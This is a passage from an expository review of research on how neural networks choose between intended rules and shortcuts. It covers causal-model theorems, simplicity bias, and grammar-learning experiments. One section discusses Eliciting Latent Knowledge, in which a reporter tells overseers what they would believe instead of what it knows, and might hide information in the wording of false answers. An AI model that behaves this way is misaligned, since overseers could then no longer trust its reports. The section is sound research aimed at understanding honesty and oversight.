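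They prove that if an agent has zero regret under every mixture of such interventions, an observer could work out from its choices a complete causal model of everything that affects the reward, including which variables influence which, and with what probabilities. If the regret is small but not zero, the recovered model is approximate and may lack weak causal links.

The proof relies on the points at which the agent switches from one option to another. Suppose one intervention makes option A better and another makes option B better, and the agent knows the probability of each. If it switches to A once the probability of the first intervention reaches 25%, then A's advantage under the first must be three times B's advantage under the second. Enough of these switching points determine the whole model.

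The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The agent's decision must not change the parts of the world that determine its reward. Sorting photographs qualifies and playing a game doesn't, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.
- The agent must do well under all mixtures of interventions on all the relevant variables, including ones it can't observe. No training set covers that range. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer shifts to have learned only part of the causal model.
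- The observer must know the reward function, which stays the same throughout.

The agent also knows which shift has occurred, but this makes the result stronger, since coping with unknown shifts is harder.

None of this means that varied training produces a robust agent. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't identify. (Minimax regret training tries to produce robustness directly, by concentrating on the conditions where regret is highest.)

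A causal model also doesn't determine which goal an agent pursues. Richens and Everitt prove that the same model is enough to find the best policy for any reward that depends on the variables in it. An agent that pursued a proxy goal perfectly under every shift would need an accurate model of whatever affects that goal. The theorem applies to the intended goal only if the agent performs well on it under every shift, and a designer worried about proxy goals can't assume that.

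Later results relax some of the conditions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) is a companion result for agents that can achieve many different goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes low regret only on average over a set of tasks, and allows for agents that act partly at random or see only part of their surroundings. The tasks amount to bets, such as whether an action will have a certain result more than k times in n attempts, and an agent can bet well only if its choices reflect the true probabilities. Nayebi also points out that no such theorem can show that an agent makes distinctions its tasks never test. For example, if no task in the warehouse separates shape from colour, an agent can have low regret there without separating them.

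### Examples that the designer cannot label

A distinguishing example helps only if the designer knows its correct label. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case where the designer doesn't know it. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions, and its reporter answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answers.

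Two different reporters would answer all of those questions correctly. The "direct translator" translates the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. The "human simulator" answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. The two disagree if a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so well that no person could tell. People would label that case "the diamond is there", which trains the reporter to be a human simulator. As with the ink marks around skin lesions, the shortcut fits the labels better than the intended rule. If people label only the cases they are sure of, the two reporters have the same loss no matter how many examples there are.

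Christiano and colleagues propose several ways to get better labels, and try to find a possible situation in which each would fail:

| Source of labels | How the wrong reporter could survive |
|---|---|
| A person who operates the vault, tries to fool other people and then reports what really happened | It reasons as well as possible with human concepts, and so sees through any trick a person could devise |
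| People whose AI assistants help them understand more | The predictor may have learned things that would cost far too much to discover and explain in this way |
| People who adopt whatever model of the world predicts the videos best | That model may contain nothing recognizable as a "diamond", so people can't use it to label anything |

They also consider penalizing the human simulator more than the direct translator. A penalty on complexity might do this, since the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the translator gets longer as the predictor's concepts move further from human ones, while the simulator stays the same length. If the predictor tracks atoms, the translator needs a long definition even to count the people in a room.

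Christiano and colleagues found a penalty on computing time more promising. The direct translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached, whereas the simulator has to reason from the video afresh. The penalty works only if the training questions require reasoning hard enough to make the simulator slow. The researchers couldn't rule out that a cleverly chosen dataset would do this, even though the simulator's answers would still be correct.

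Another proposal is to check whether answers to many related questions are consistent. A reporter could pass by learning to give consistent answers that aren't necessarily true, though Christiano and colleagues describe their argument for this as far from watertight. Their organization, the Alignment Research Center, later offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to each main family of proposals. For example, several entrants proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers help another AI system with some task, but the reporter could encode useful information in the wording of false answers.

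Christiano and colleagues don't estimate how likely these counterexamples are to arise. They find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly, because the predictor already contains the answers.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy that gives feedback only on an agent's behaviour can be certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Following Richens and Everitt, they define a capable agent as one that performs as well as possible under every shift, so even an agent with an accurate causal model may tell people what they would believe instead of what it knows. The theorem covers training that is indifferent between equally capable agents, but real networks have a simplicity bias, which could favour either an honest agent or a dishonest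 one.

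## What neural networks treat as simple

A designer who knew which rules are simple for a network would need far fewer training examples to teach it the intended one. Researchers estimate which rules are simple either by giving networks random weights and counting how often each rule results, or by training networks on data that fits two rules and checking which one they learned.

### Rules from random weights

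A Boolean function of seven bits gives a yes or no answer to each of the 128 possible strings of seven 0s and 1s, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times, without any training, and recorded which function it computed each time. Simple functions came up repeatedly, although the network would almost certainly never have produced the same function twice if all of them were equally likely.

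The researchers measured the complexity of each list with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is related to the compression method behind ZIP files. It scans the list from left to right and counts the new patterns. A list of 64 noes followed by 64 yeses has far fewer new patterns than a list made by flipping coins. The researchers used this measure as a stand-in for the length of the shortest program that prints the list.

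Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis had reported in 2018 that the probability of a rule has a ceiling, which falls exponentially as complexity rises. Approximately:

probability of a rule ≤ 2^(b − a × complexity)

Here a and b are constants. For networks with the standard activation function, the result hardly depended on how the random weights were drawn, and other measures of complexity gave similar results. Since the formula gives only an upper bound, a particular simple rule can still be rare.

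The number of rules doubles with each extra bit of complexity, which counteracts the exponential preference for simple ones. If the probability of each rule halves with each extra bit, the two effects cancel, and the rule a random network computes is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues observed nearly this pattern. If each extra bit instead divided a rule's probability by 1.87 (2 to the power 0.9), rules 100 bits more complex would be about 1,000 times as likely in total, because there are so many more of them.

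Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference for simplicity by switching the activation function to tanh and drawing the starting weights from a distribution eight times as wide. The simplest lists were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average list, but the network now produced mostly complex ones. The researchers then trained tanh networks, some with narrow starting weights and some with wide, on 64 of the strings until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. When the target rule was simple, the networks with wide starting weights did much worse. They usually settled on a rule more complex than the target, while the networks with narrow starting weights usually settled on a simpler one. Neither did well on very complex targets. A learner with no preference, choosing at random among the 2⁶⁴ lists that fit the training answers, did no better than chance.

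### Adding the training data

The frequencies under random weights serve as a prior, the probability of each rule before any training. Training data eliminates every rule that gets a training label wrong, and the surviving rules keep their relative probabilities. A rule that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs survives N random examples with probability (1 − ε)^N. On average, its final probability is therefore roughly proportional to:

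prior probability × (1 − ε)^N

Suppose the colour rule starts out 1,000 times as likely as the shape rule. If colour is wrong for 2% of toys, the two rules become equally likely after about 340 random photographs. If colour is never wrong, the colour rule stays 1,000 times as likely. This agrees with the calculation from description lengths, except that here a single blue ball eliminates the plain colour rule, and "colour, with this exception" counts as a separate, less probable rule.

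Mingard and colleagues checked the formula against 1,000 training runs for each case. They grouped rules by complexity and estimated each group's survival from the five rules in it closest to the target. The predictions matched the main pattern of what the trained networks learned, for three target rules, several training set sizes and both spreads of starting weights.

That agreement matters because real training adjusts weights step by step rather than drawing them at random. An earlier comparison by some of the same researchers found that training and random sampling arrive at rules with similar probabilities, to a first approximation, on many datasets and architectures. They still expect training to add biases of its own, and suspect that these account for much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4.

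The full method has only been practical for tiny problems. For handwritten digits, the researchers showed that drawing the starting weights from a wider range made random networks more complex and trained ones less accurate, but they couldn't calculate how the data would narrow the choice of function. All their tests also used new inputs of the same kind as the training data, so the tests couldn't distinguish the intended rule from a shortcut that held for all those inputs.

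### A digit next to a photograph

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained networks on images that contained both an easy cue, a handwritten digit, and a hard one, a photograph. Images in one class joined a 0 to a car, and images in the other joined a 1 to a truck. To find out which half a trained network used, they shuffled the digits across the test images while leaving the photographs in place, and separately did the reverse.

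Four standard image networks used only the digit. Shuffling the photographs had no effect on their answers and almost none on their confidence, while shuffling the digits lowered their accuracy to chance. Yet one of the four scored 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs weren't too hard to learn. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports the same pattern, with about 48% accuracy after randomizing the digits and 99.9% after randomizing the photographs.

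A second set of experiments used lists of numbers, which let Shah and colleagues define simplicity exactly, as the fewest straight pieces needed in a boundary between the classes. In one number, the classes fell on either side of zero, so a single cut separated them. In the others, the classes alternated in five bands, which takes four cuts. A network given one simple number and 249 banded ones used only the simple one, and it still ranked the examples perfectly when all 249 banded numbers were shuffled. When the simple number was removed, networks learned the bands and scored 100%. Adding more cues that agree with a shortcut, which is one kind of variety, had no effect in this case.

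The researchers also proved a version of this result for networks with one hidden layer whose inputs contain one simple number, one number with three bands, and many irrelevant numbers. The weights on the simple number soon grow far larger than those on the banded number, which barely change during training. This happens even if the two classes are much closer together on the simple number than on the banded one, so that a small change to the simple number can push an example across the boundary.

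Random weights can also be more likely to produce a simple solution than a complex one. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that Chiang and colleagues calculated that, in an example from Shah and colleagues, the simple solution takes up about a million times as much of the space of possible weights as the complex one. If training chose at random among the weights that fit the training data, the simple solution would be favored by the same factor, or about 20 bits.

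Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, got networks to use the photograph by restricting their weights during training. The first, unrestricted run again relied on the digit alone. Swapping in digits from the other class raised the error rate to nearly 100%, while swapping the photographs had no effect. Yunis then found the three directions in which each weight matrix acted most strongly and started a new run from fresh weights that was barred from using them. After many such rounds, each adding to the barred directions, swapping the photographs raised the error rate to more than 70%.

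In the first layer, the two strongest directions from the first run clearly detected digits. The method therefore worked by removing the shortcut, much as hiding the planted signal did in the experiments on nested arithmetic. However, errors on ordinary test images rose as the networks began to rely on the harder photographs. The method failed on larger image networks, where its features were no more varied than those from retraining with different random seeds.

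It is hard to know how far such all-or-nothing results carry over to ordinary data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers have demonstrated extreme simplicity bias on partly artificial images because nobody has a general definition of a feature. Researchers can easily shuffle half of a joined image, but they have no comparable way to shuffle the shapes in ordinary photographs without changing anything else.

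### When the easier cue is less reliable

The digit and the photograph both predicted the label in training, so which one the network used depended mainly on which was easier to learn. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). A network can rely on a highly available feature even when another feature is more predictive.

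Shah and colleagues trained networks on data in which one simple number was uninformative for 10% of examples, so a rule based on it could be right at most 95% of the time. The other numbers always predicted the label, but each had seven bands. Networks of six sizes scored about 95% on the test and dropped to chance when the researchers shuffled the simple number. Trained without that number, networks of the same sizes scored 100%. The researchers had tried many combinations of training settings and kept the best.

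The simple rule failed on about one training example in 20, so following it alone would give about 95% training accuracy. The networks reached between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they must have fitted most of the exceptions some other way, presumably by memorizing them, which is the "colour, with these exceptions" outcome. A network that can learn the intended rule from a dataset of a given size when there is no easier cue may therefore not learn it when there is one.

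A likely reason, which Yunis describes, is that training changes the weights very little for examples the network already gets right with confidence. Once the network has learned the shortcut, ambiguous examples therefore barely move it towards the intended rule, and most further movement towards that rule comes from examples on which the shortcut fails. Pezeshki and colleagues call this effect gradient starvation.

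### A rule with two exceptions

People also tend to learn the simple rule first. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, asked 207 people to sort drawings of bugs into good and bad. Wings, body pattern and antennae each came in two versions, making eight kinds of bug. One feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six kinds and the wrong answer for two. For each person, the researchers trained a small network on the same 240 trials in the same order.

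When exceptions made up a quarter of the trials throughout, 48% of people were following the one-feature rule by the middle of training, and 25% had learned the rule with its exceptions. Early on, people got the exceptions right only 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing, as you would expect if they were applying the rule to them. The networks went through the same phase.

Some people and networks saw few exceptions at first and more later, while others saw the reverse. All of them saw each kind of bug equally often in total. The table gives the share that had learned the rule and its exceptions by the final test.

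| How common exceptions were during training | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Increasingly common | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Equally common throughout | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Increasingly rare | 19.4% | 29.2% |

Networks trained on the same share of distinguishing examples can thus learn different rules depending on the order of the examples. Part of the difference between networks came from the last examples they saw. When Rubruck and colleagues added the same balanced block of trials to the end of every network's training, the harm from making exceptions rarer disappeared, while the benefit from making them more common shrank but remained.

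The networks match people closely partly because the researchers chose the networks' learning rate, internal noise and rate of random answers to fit the human data. The benefit of introducing exceptions gradually is stronger evidence, since it appeared for networks in 34 of the 35 settings they tried.

A second experiment, with 1,027 people and matching networks, varied what the learners practised beforehand. Some first learned a one-feature rule for a different set of bugs, while others learned a rule that needed two features together. By the end of ordinary training, networks that had first learned the one-feature rule got 71% of the exceptions right, against 74% for the other networks. They gained more from a gradual introduction of exceptions, 5.1 percentage points against 1.8, and people differed in the same direction.

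After practice on one feature, the networks represented the eight bugs almost along a single line, so the other features barely affected the networks' internal activity. When the researchers froze the weights of the internal layer, the earlier practice no longer affected the benefit. A network's earlier tasks can therefore change which rules it learns easily later, even if those tasks used different examples.

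### Short in English, long for a network

The two-feature rule in that experiment accepted round wings with a heart-patterned body, or double wings with a striped one. The networks got 53% right in the first block of practice with this rule, against 64% with the one-feature rule, even though "the two features match" is hardly longer in English than "the wings are round". Neither feature predicts the answer by itself, so a network can't begin to learn the rule by giving more weight to one of them.

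A more extreme case is a rule that divides numbers into bands and answers "yes in the odd-numbered bands". The wording is the same for five bands or 5,000, but by Shah and colleagues' measure the boundary grows from four pieces to 4,999. They note that the usual training methods can fail altogether on repeating patterns with many bands.

A designer therefore can't tell from a verbal description whether the intended rule is simpler for a network than a shortcut. "Sort by shape" and "sort by colour" are equally short, yet the networks that Scimeca and colleagues trained relied mainly on colour. Comparing learning curves for the separate rules, as Marty and colleagues did, is safer, although the experiment with the unreliable cue shows that a network can learn a rule differently when another rule competes with it.

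Researchers don't agree on one measure of simplicity. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several that aren't equivalent, including how quickly a network's output changes as its input changes and how many flat pieces make up the function it computes. A rule can be simple by one measure and complex by another, so showing that networks have a simplicity bias with numbers in bands doesn't show that they prefer short programs.

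By many of these measures, networks learn simpler patterns earlier. Image classifiers first learn how the average images of each class differ, and language models first learn how common each word is, then which pairs of words go together. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) offer a common explanation for several types of network in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. In this account, training passes near a series of points where progress almost stalls, and the network reaches a more complex solution after each one.

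But *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more study of training, suggests that networks may fundamentally prefer patterns that occur unusually often. They would then learn simple patterns first only because nature or the way people collect data makes those patterns common. If this is right, a developer could change what a network learns first by changing how often each pattern appears, even without adding an example that contradicts the shortcut. None of the experiments above cleanly separates the two explanations.

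### Whether the preference is wanted

The main evidence that simplicity bias helps neural networks generalize comes from Mingard and colleagues. They found that nearly all the rules that fit the training data are useless on new inputs, and that weakening the preference for simple rules made predictions worse. This preference helps only when the target rule is itself simple.

Many standard tasks do seem to have simple targets, such as ordinary image classification, which the standard activation function suits well. But Teney and colleagues found that the same preference for simplicity hindered generalization on other tasks. They tested tabular data, regression problems, algorithmic tasks and datasets with known shortcuts, which they expected to need functions with sharp transitions. In all four areas, networks generalized better with activation functions fitted to the dataset, because they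 learned more complex solutions.

The preference for simplicity is most familiar for leading networks to learn shortcuts, but it can also reduce accuracy on new examples of the same kind as the training data, as it did with the unreliable simple number. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that it can harm some groups even when the data contains equal numbers of examples from each group and no obvious shortcut, because one group's examples may be more complex for the model than another's.

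*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that simple explanations are usually a sensible choice, but that a problem engineers have failed to solve for decades is unlikely to have a trivial solution. A trivial solution that appears to work therefore probably relies on a shortcut. The researchers used a small network to detect such cases. If it does well on a problem that should be too hard for it, the dataset probably contains a shortcut. This check doesn't require anyone to guess the shortcut beforehand, but it can only find shortcuts simple enough for the small network to learn.

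## Grammar experiments on word order and sentence structure

In experiments on English grammar, researchers can state the intended rule and the shortcut exactly and control every sentence a network trains on. The two rules come from an old debate about how children learn to ask questions.

English speakers turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does" or "is", to the front, so "My walrus does move" becomes "Does my walrus move?" When a statement has two auxiliaries, the linear rule moves the first one. The hierarchical rule, which is correct, moves the auxiliary of the main clause, so it depends on how words group into phrases and clauses. Verb agreement allows the same two kinds of rule, because a verb could agree with the nearest noun before it (linear) or with its subject (hierarchical).

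| | Question formation | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous example | My walrus does move the dogs that do wait. | My zebra by the yak swims. |
| Distinguishing example | My walrus who doesn't sing does move. | My zebra by the yaks … |
| Linear rule gives | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? | swim |
| Hierarchical rule gives | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? | swims |

As Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2010) describe in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that a person could go through life without hearing a question that decides between the two rules. Yet children of three to five form such questions correctly, which Chomsky took as evidence of inborn knowledge. An untrained network has no knowledge of English, so training one can show what a learner does when it starts without any.

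Later experiments reused the training data from *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020). In the version for questions, half of the 100,000 examples turn a statement into a question, and all of these fit both the hierarchical rule and the linear rule. The other half only require copying a statement. Some of the copied statements are like "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", so this structure appears in training but is never turned into a question. The out-of-distribution test checks the first word of the network's question. A network that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%, one that follows the linear rule scores 0%, and one that guesses among the four auxiliaries scores 25%.

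### Training for longer and predicting every word

In early experiments, networks usually learned the linear rule. McCoy and colleagues found this in most recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, and *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (Petty and Frank, 2021) found it in Transformers. *Coloring the Blank Slate* (Mueller, Frank and colleagues, 2022) reported that models already trained on ordinary text generally used the hierarchical rule, while models trained from scratch relied mainly on word order.

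Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, then trained networks from scratch for much longer, and these learned the hierarchical rule. The networks soon answered nearly all ordinary test questions correctly, which is when earlier researchers had stopped training. Their average score on distinguishing questions was below 40% at that point, but rose to close to 90% by the end of training on the same data. The researchers call this structural grokking. The network moves from one general rule to another, rather than from memorizing to a general rule as in ordinary grokking.

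Network depth also mattered. Murty and colleagues trained networks of two to ten layers, using ten random seeds for each depth. Most seeds succeeded at intermediate depths, and few or none did at the shallowest and deepest.

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, noticed another difference between the studies. Murty and colleagues had trained their networks as language models, which predict every word of the statement and the question, while the earlier Transformers predicted only the question. Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five tasks, with five seeds each. The tasks covered question formation in English and German, passive sentences, changes of tense, and agreement.

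Nearly every combination scored close to 100% on ordinary tests. Only the language-modelling objective also did well on distinguishing examples in all five tasks. It averaged about 75% on English questions and on tense, with some seeds reaching 100%. A recurrent network also learned the hierarchical rule instead of the linear one when trained with this objective.

Predicting every word may not be necessary. A close variant, which reads the text the same way but computes the loss only on the output, matched language modelling on German questions and passives at some network sizes. On English questions, its best average was 60%, compared with 76% for language modelling.

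Networks trained to predict only the output scored well on changing tense, but they may not have learned the intended rule. The subject is always the first noun in that dataset, so a network could also pass by making the verb agree with the first noun. The examples ruled out only agreement with the nearest noun. Ahuja and colleagues tried to recover each word's grammatical category from inside these networks and succeeded only 50% of the time, compared with 99% for the language models.

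A network's architecture can also lead it to prefer the hierarchical rule. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) reports that some networks with a stack clearly favoured this rule for questions. A stack is a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, which suits nested clauses.

### Scoring whole grammars

Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a network with a simplicity bias can learn the hierarchical rule "move the auxiliary of the main clause", even though the linear rule "move the first auxiliary" looks simpler, because the relevant comparison is between whole grammars. A language model has to predict all the words in its training sentences, and the simplest grammar for doing that may be hierarchical even if the linear rule for one task is shorter.

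To test this, they adapted a method from Perfors and colleagues. A grammar here is a list of rules for building sentences, with a probability for each rule. The sentences are sequences of word categories, called sentence types. "The walrus sings" and "my zebra swims" are the same type. Ahuja and colleagues compared four grammars for verb agreement:

- The hierarchical grammar builds sentences from phrases, and can use the same definition of a phrase wherever that phrase occurs.
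- The linear grammar builds sentences from left to right, so it often needs separate rules for the same phrase in different positions.
- The memorized list contains every sentence type in the training data and nothing else.
- The one-state grammar lets any category follow any other, and records only how common each one is.

Each grammar's score is the logarithm of its probability given the data, leaving out a constant that is the same for all four:

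score = log prior + log likelihood

The prior is lower for grammars with more symbols and rules. The likelihood is the probability that the grammar would produce the sentence types in the data. Scores are negative, and the best grammar has the score closest to zero. Dividing a score by −0.69 converts it to bits, so the trade-off is the same as in the crossover formula, applied to whole sentences instead of labels.

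The researchers made two training sets of 50,000 sentences each, one with 120 sentence types and one with 12. They kept only types that both the hierarchical and linear grammars can produce, so neither set contained an example that distinguishes the two grammars.

| Grammar | 120 types: prior | Likelihood | Score | 12 types: prior | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | **−1006** | −169 | −34 | −203 |
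| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| Memorized list | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −281 | −30 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −51 | −121 | **−172** |

The memorized list gives each of the 120 types a probability of 1/120. The natural logarithm of 1/120 is −4.79, so the list's fit, summed over all 120 types, is about −574. No other grammar fits as well, but writing out the whole list carries a penalty of 4,567. The one-state grammar has almost nothing to write down but fits very poorly.

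With 120 types, the linear grammar fits the data slightly better than the hierarchical one, by 23 nats, but its log prior is 252 nats lower. The hierarchical grammar therefore scores higher overall by 229 nats, or about 330 bits. With 12 types, the hierarchical grammar still scores higher than the linear one, but the one-state grammar scores higher than both, because 12 types are too few for the better fit from describing phrases to outweigh the added complexity.

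Variety favoured the hierarchical grammar because it lengthened the linear grammar more. From the small grammars to the large ones, the hierarchical grammar grew from 21 rules to 38 and the linear one from 22 to 63. The extra sentence types made the intended, hierarchical grammar the shorter description of everything else in the data, and adopting that grammar also settled how to treat the distinguishing sentences. This happened even though the extra types never contradicted the linear rule, just as 200 scattered colours would never contradict the colour rule in the warehouse.

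The Transformers mostly behaved as the scores would suggest. Networks trained on 120 types chose the verb that agrees with the subject in nearly 100% of sentences that distinguish the two rules. Networks trained on 12 types did so about half the time, so they preferred neither rule. That fits the one-state grammar scoring best, since it has no agreement rule. The exception was two-layer networks trained on the 12 types, which followed the linear rule almost every time.

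Perfors and colleagues had found a similar progression in real sentences that adults spoke to a child called Adam. The memorized list scored best on the eight most frequent sentence types, the one-state grammar on 37 and 67 types, and a hierarchical grammar on 268 or more. On all 2,336 types, the hierarchical grammar's log probability was 101 higher than that of the best linear grammar, which makes it about 10⁴³ times as probable.

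### How far the scores explain the networks

The scores depend on how well each kind of grammar was written by hand. Ahuja and colleagues also ran an automatic search that merged redundant symbols, and for 120 types the hierarchical grammar's lead fell from 229 to 67. A better linear grammar might reduce it further. A similar search on Adam's corpus widened the lead from 101 to 311. For 12 types, merging produced a grammar that scored better than the one-state grammar (−155 versus −172), but it no longer followed only the hierarchical rule. Changing how strongly the prior penalized extra symbols and rules didn't change which grammar scored best on either set.

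A bigger worry is that the scores count each sentence type once, however many sentences belong to it, while a network trains on all 50,000 sentences, or about 417 per type. Multiplying the likelihoods by 417 would give the memorized list clearly the best score, followed by the linear grammar and then the hierarchical one. Perfors and colleagues also found that a non-hierarchical grammar scored best when they counted every sentence in their corpus. They defend counting types by arguing that people may store common sentences and repeat them whole. A model that allowed for this again favoured the hierarchical grammar. Nobody has shown that Transformers count types in this way.

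Ahuja and colleagues say they have found only a correlation between what networks do and what an ideal learner would do, and they don't claim the networks contain these grammars.

The larger training set had more sentence structures, but it also had relative clauses, such as "who doesn't sing", which the smaller one lacked. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of having more structures from the effect of having nested ones.

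### Two rules inside one network

A network's answers don't show whether it has computed more than one rule. Ahuja and colleagues looked for other rules by switching off attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that determine which earlier words it draws information from. They left the weights unchanged and searched the network's 48 heads for subsets that followed one rule or the other.

Partway through training, one network scored 30% on distinguishing questions, but a subset of its heads scored 100%, matching the hierarchical rule. Another subset matched the linear rule, scoring 0% on those questions and 100% on ordinary ones. Searches could find the linear subset after about 6,000 training steps and the hierarchical one after about 9,000, when the full network still scored only 5%. Both subsets remained for the rest of training, even as the full network's answers moved towards the hierarchical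 rule. The same searches failed on networks with random weights, so switching off heads doesn't create the rules by itself.

The researchers then added 10,000 distinguishing examples to the 100,000 ambiguous ones. The full network reached 100% within a few thousand steps and stayed there. Across 128 search settings, they never found a subset that followed the linear rule. When they instead added 10,000 examples that fit only the linear rule, the network scored 0%, and no subset followed the hierarchical rule while still answering ordinary questions correctly.

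Failing to find a rule doesn't prove that it is absent, but the reversed experiment makes the explanation more convincing. It also shows that the network didn't keep the linear rule and memorize the exceptions, as networks can when exceptions are rare. Exceptions made up 9% of the data here, and the experiment doesn't show how small a share would have been enough to prevent this.

Distinguishing examples thus appear to have prevented the shortcut from forming. With ambiguous data, the shortcut remained even in networks that mostly gave the right answers. One unexplained result is that the search found neither rule in networks with a single head per layer, although those networks scored about 70% on distinguishing questions.

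### Nested clauses and the number of sentence structures

Ahuja and colleagues' training sets differ in both nested clauses (complexity) and the number of sentence structures (diversity), and Qin and colleagues separated the two. Their nested clauses are centre-embedded, meaning they interrupt the main clause, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table". In right-branching sentences, extra material follows the part it modifies without interrupting the main clause. Qin and colleagues count structures by their syntax trees, which are diagrams of how the words of a sentence group into phrases.

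In a right-branching sentence, the verb usually comes right after its subject, so the previous word is enough to predict the verb's form. A centre-embedded clause separates the subject from the verb, can be any length and has its own verb.

Qin and colleagues kept the ambiguous questions the same and varied the statements that the network only had to copy. None of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule when the network copied only right-branching statements or had no copying task. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, most seeds favoured the hierarchical rule. Copying a statement does not show which auxiliary to move, so the statements changed the network's preference without contradicting the linear rule.

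The extra task helped more clearly here than it did in McCoy and colleagues' work with recurrent networks. They trained one network on both questions and tense, with distinguishing examples in only one of the two tasks, and its behaviour on the other, ambiguous task hardly changed. The studies differ in architecture, objective and extra task, so it isn't clear which of these accounts for the different results.

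Small changes to the mixture had large effects. When 1% of the copied statements were right-branching and the rest centre-embedded, networks were much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule than when all were centre-embedded. Networks that copied only right-branching statements scored about 25%, no better than guessing, so they hadn't learned the linear rule either. When 1% of those statements were made centre-embedded, networks learned the linear rule and accuracy fell to 0%.

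The researchers directly varied the share of centre-embedded sentences in the experiments on changing tense, where both kinds of sentence can be ambiguous. At 5%, most seeds scored below chance on right-branching sentences that distinguish between the rules. By 50%, most seeds succeeded on both kinds.

### When variety strengthens the linear rule

To measure the effect of diversity, Qin and colleagues kept the numbers of questions and copied statements at 50,000 each and changed only the number of distinct trees among the statements. They did this once with statements that favour the hierarchical rule and once with statements that favour the linear one.

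| Number of distinct trees | All copied statements centre-embedded | 99% right-branching, 1% centre-embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Memorization (fewer than 5 trees) | Memorization |
| Intermediate | Unstable (5 to 20 trees) | Unstable |
| High | Stable hierarchical rule (50 or more trees) | Stable linear rule |

Networks that had memorized their training data could apply the hierarchical rule only to familiar structures. When trained to copy statements that all shared one syntax tree, they did well on questions built from that tree or similar ones, but did no better than chance on questions with very different trees. When the statements had five different trees, accuracy no longer depended on how similar a sentence was to the training data.

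In the unstable range, accuracy on distinguishing questions kept rising and falling during training, while accuracy on ordinary ones stayed at 100%. The researchers measured these changes as the average change in accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. Two runs could therefore differ because of their seeds, and a single run could give different answers depending on when training stopped.

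Diversity produced the results in the right-hand column as much as those in the left-hand one. Right-branching sentences allow little variety, so the researchers varied the trees of the centre-embedded 1%, about 500 statements. One would expect these sentences to help the hierarchical rule, but varying them more made the linear rule stable.

The grammar scores only partly account for this. A corpus that is 99% right-branching seldom uses the same phrase in different positions, so a linear grammar can still describe it fairly simply. But Qin and colleagues point out that comparing simplicity doesn't explain why networks learn the linear rule first, or why networks trained from different random seeds end up with different rules. They attribute both to competition between the parts of the data that favour each rule. In their view, structural grokking happens when neither part dominates, and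 a network trained on a more uniform mixture learns one rule without the delay.

Seeds can still disagree when the training mixture is uniform. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 80 seeds per condition for twice as many steps. Even when all the copied statements were the kind that favours the hierarchical rule, some runs clustered near 100% accuracy and others near 0%. They suggest the data may have lacked diversity. Qin and colleagues' measure of commitment wouldn't reveal this split, because it counts a run as committed whether its accuracy is above 95% or below 5%.

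Using larger networks didn't remove the disagreement either. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, when 90% of the statements favoured the hierarchical rule, three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%, so the larger networks were more consistent but didn't always follow the intended rule.

### From artificial sentences to real text

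Qin and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for larger models or for training on many tasks at once. Their sentences came from a small artificial grammar with a vocabulary of 72, and real text varies in many ways that a count of trees does not measure.

Training data can vary in which words occur together. In *Collocational bootstrapping*, Hobbs and McCoy (2026) varied how freely subjects combined with verbs and found a range of variability within which statistical learners reliably learned subject-verb agreement. Speech addressed to children fell within that range.

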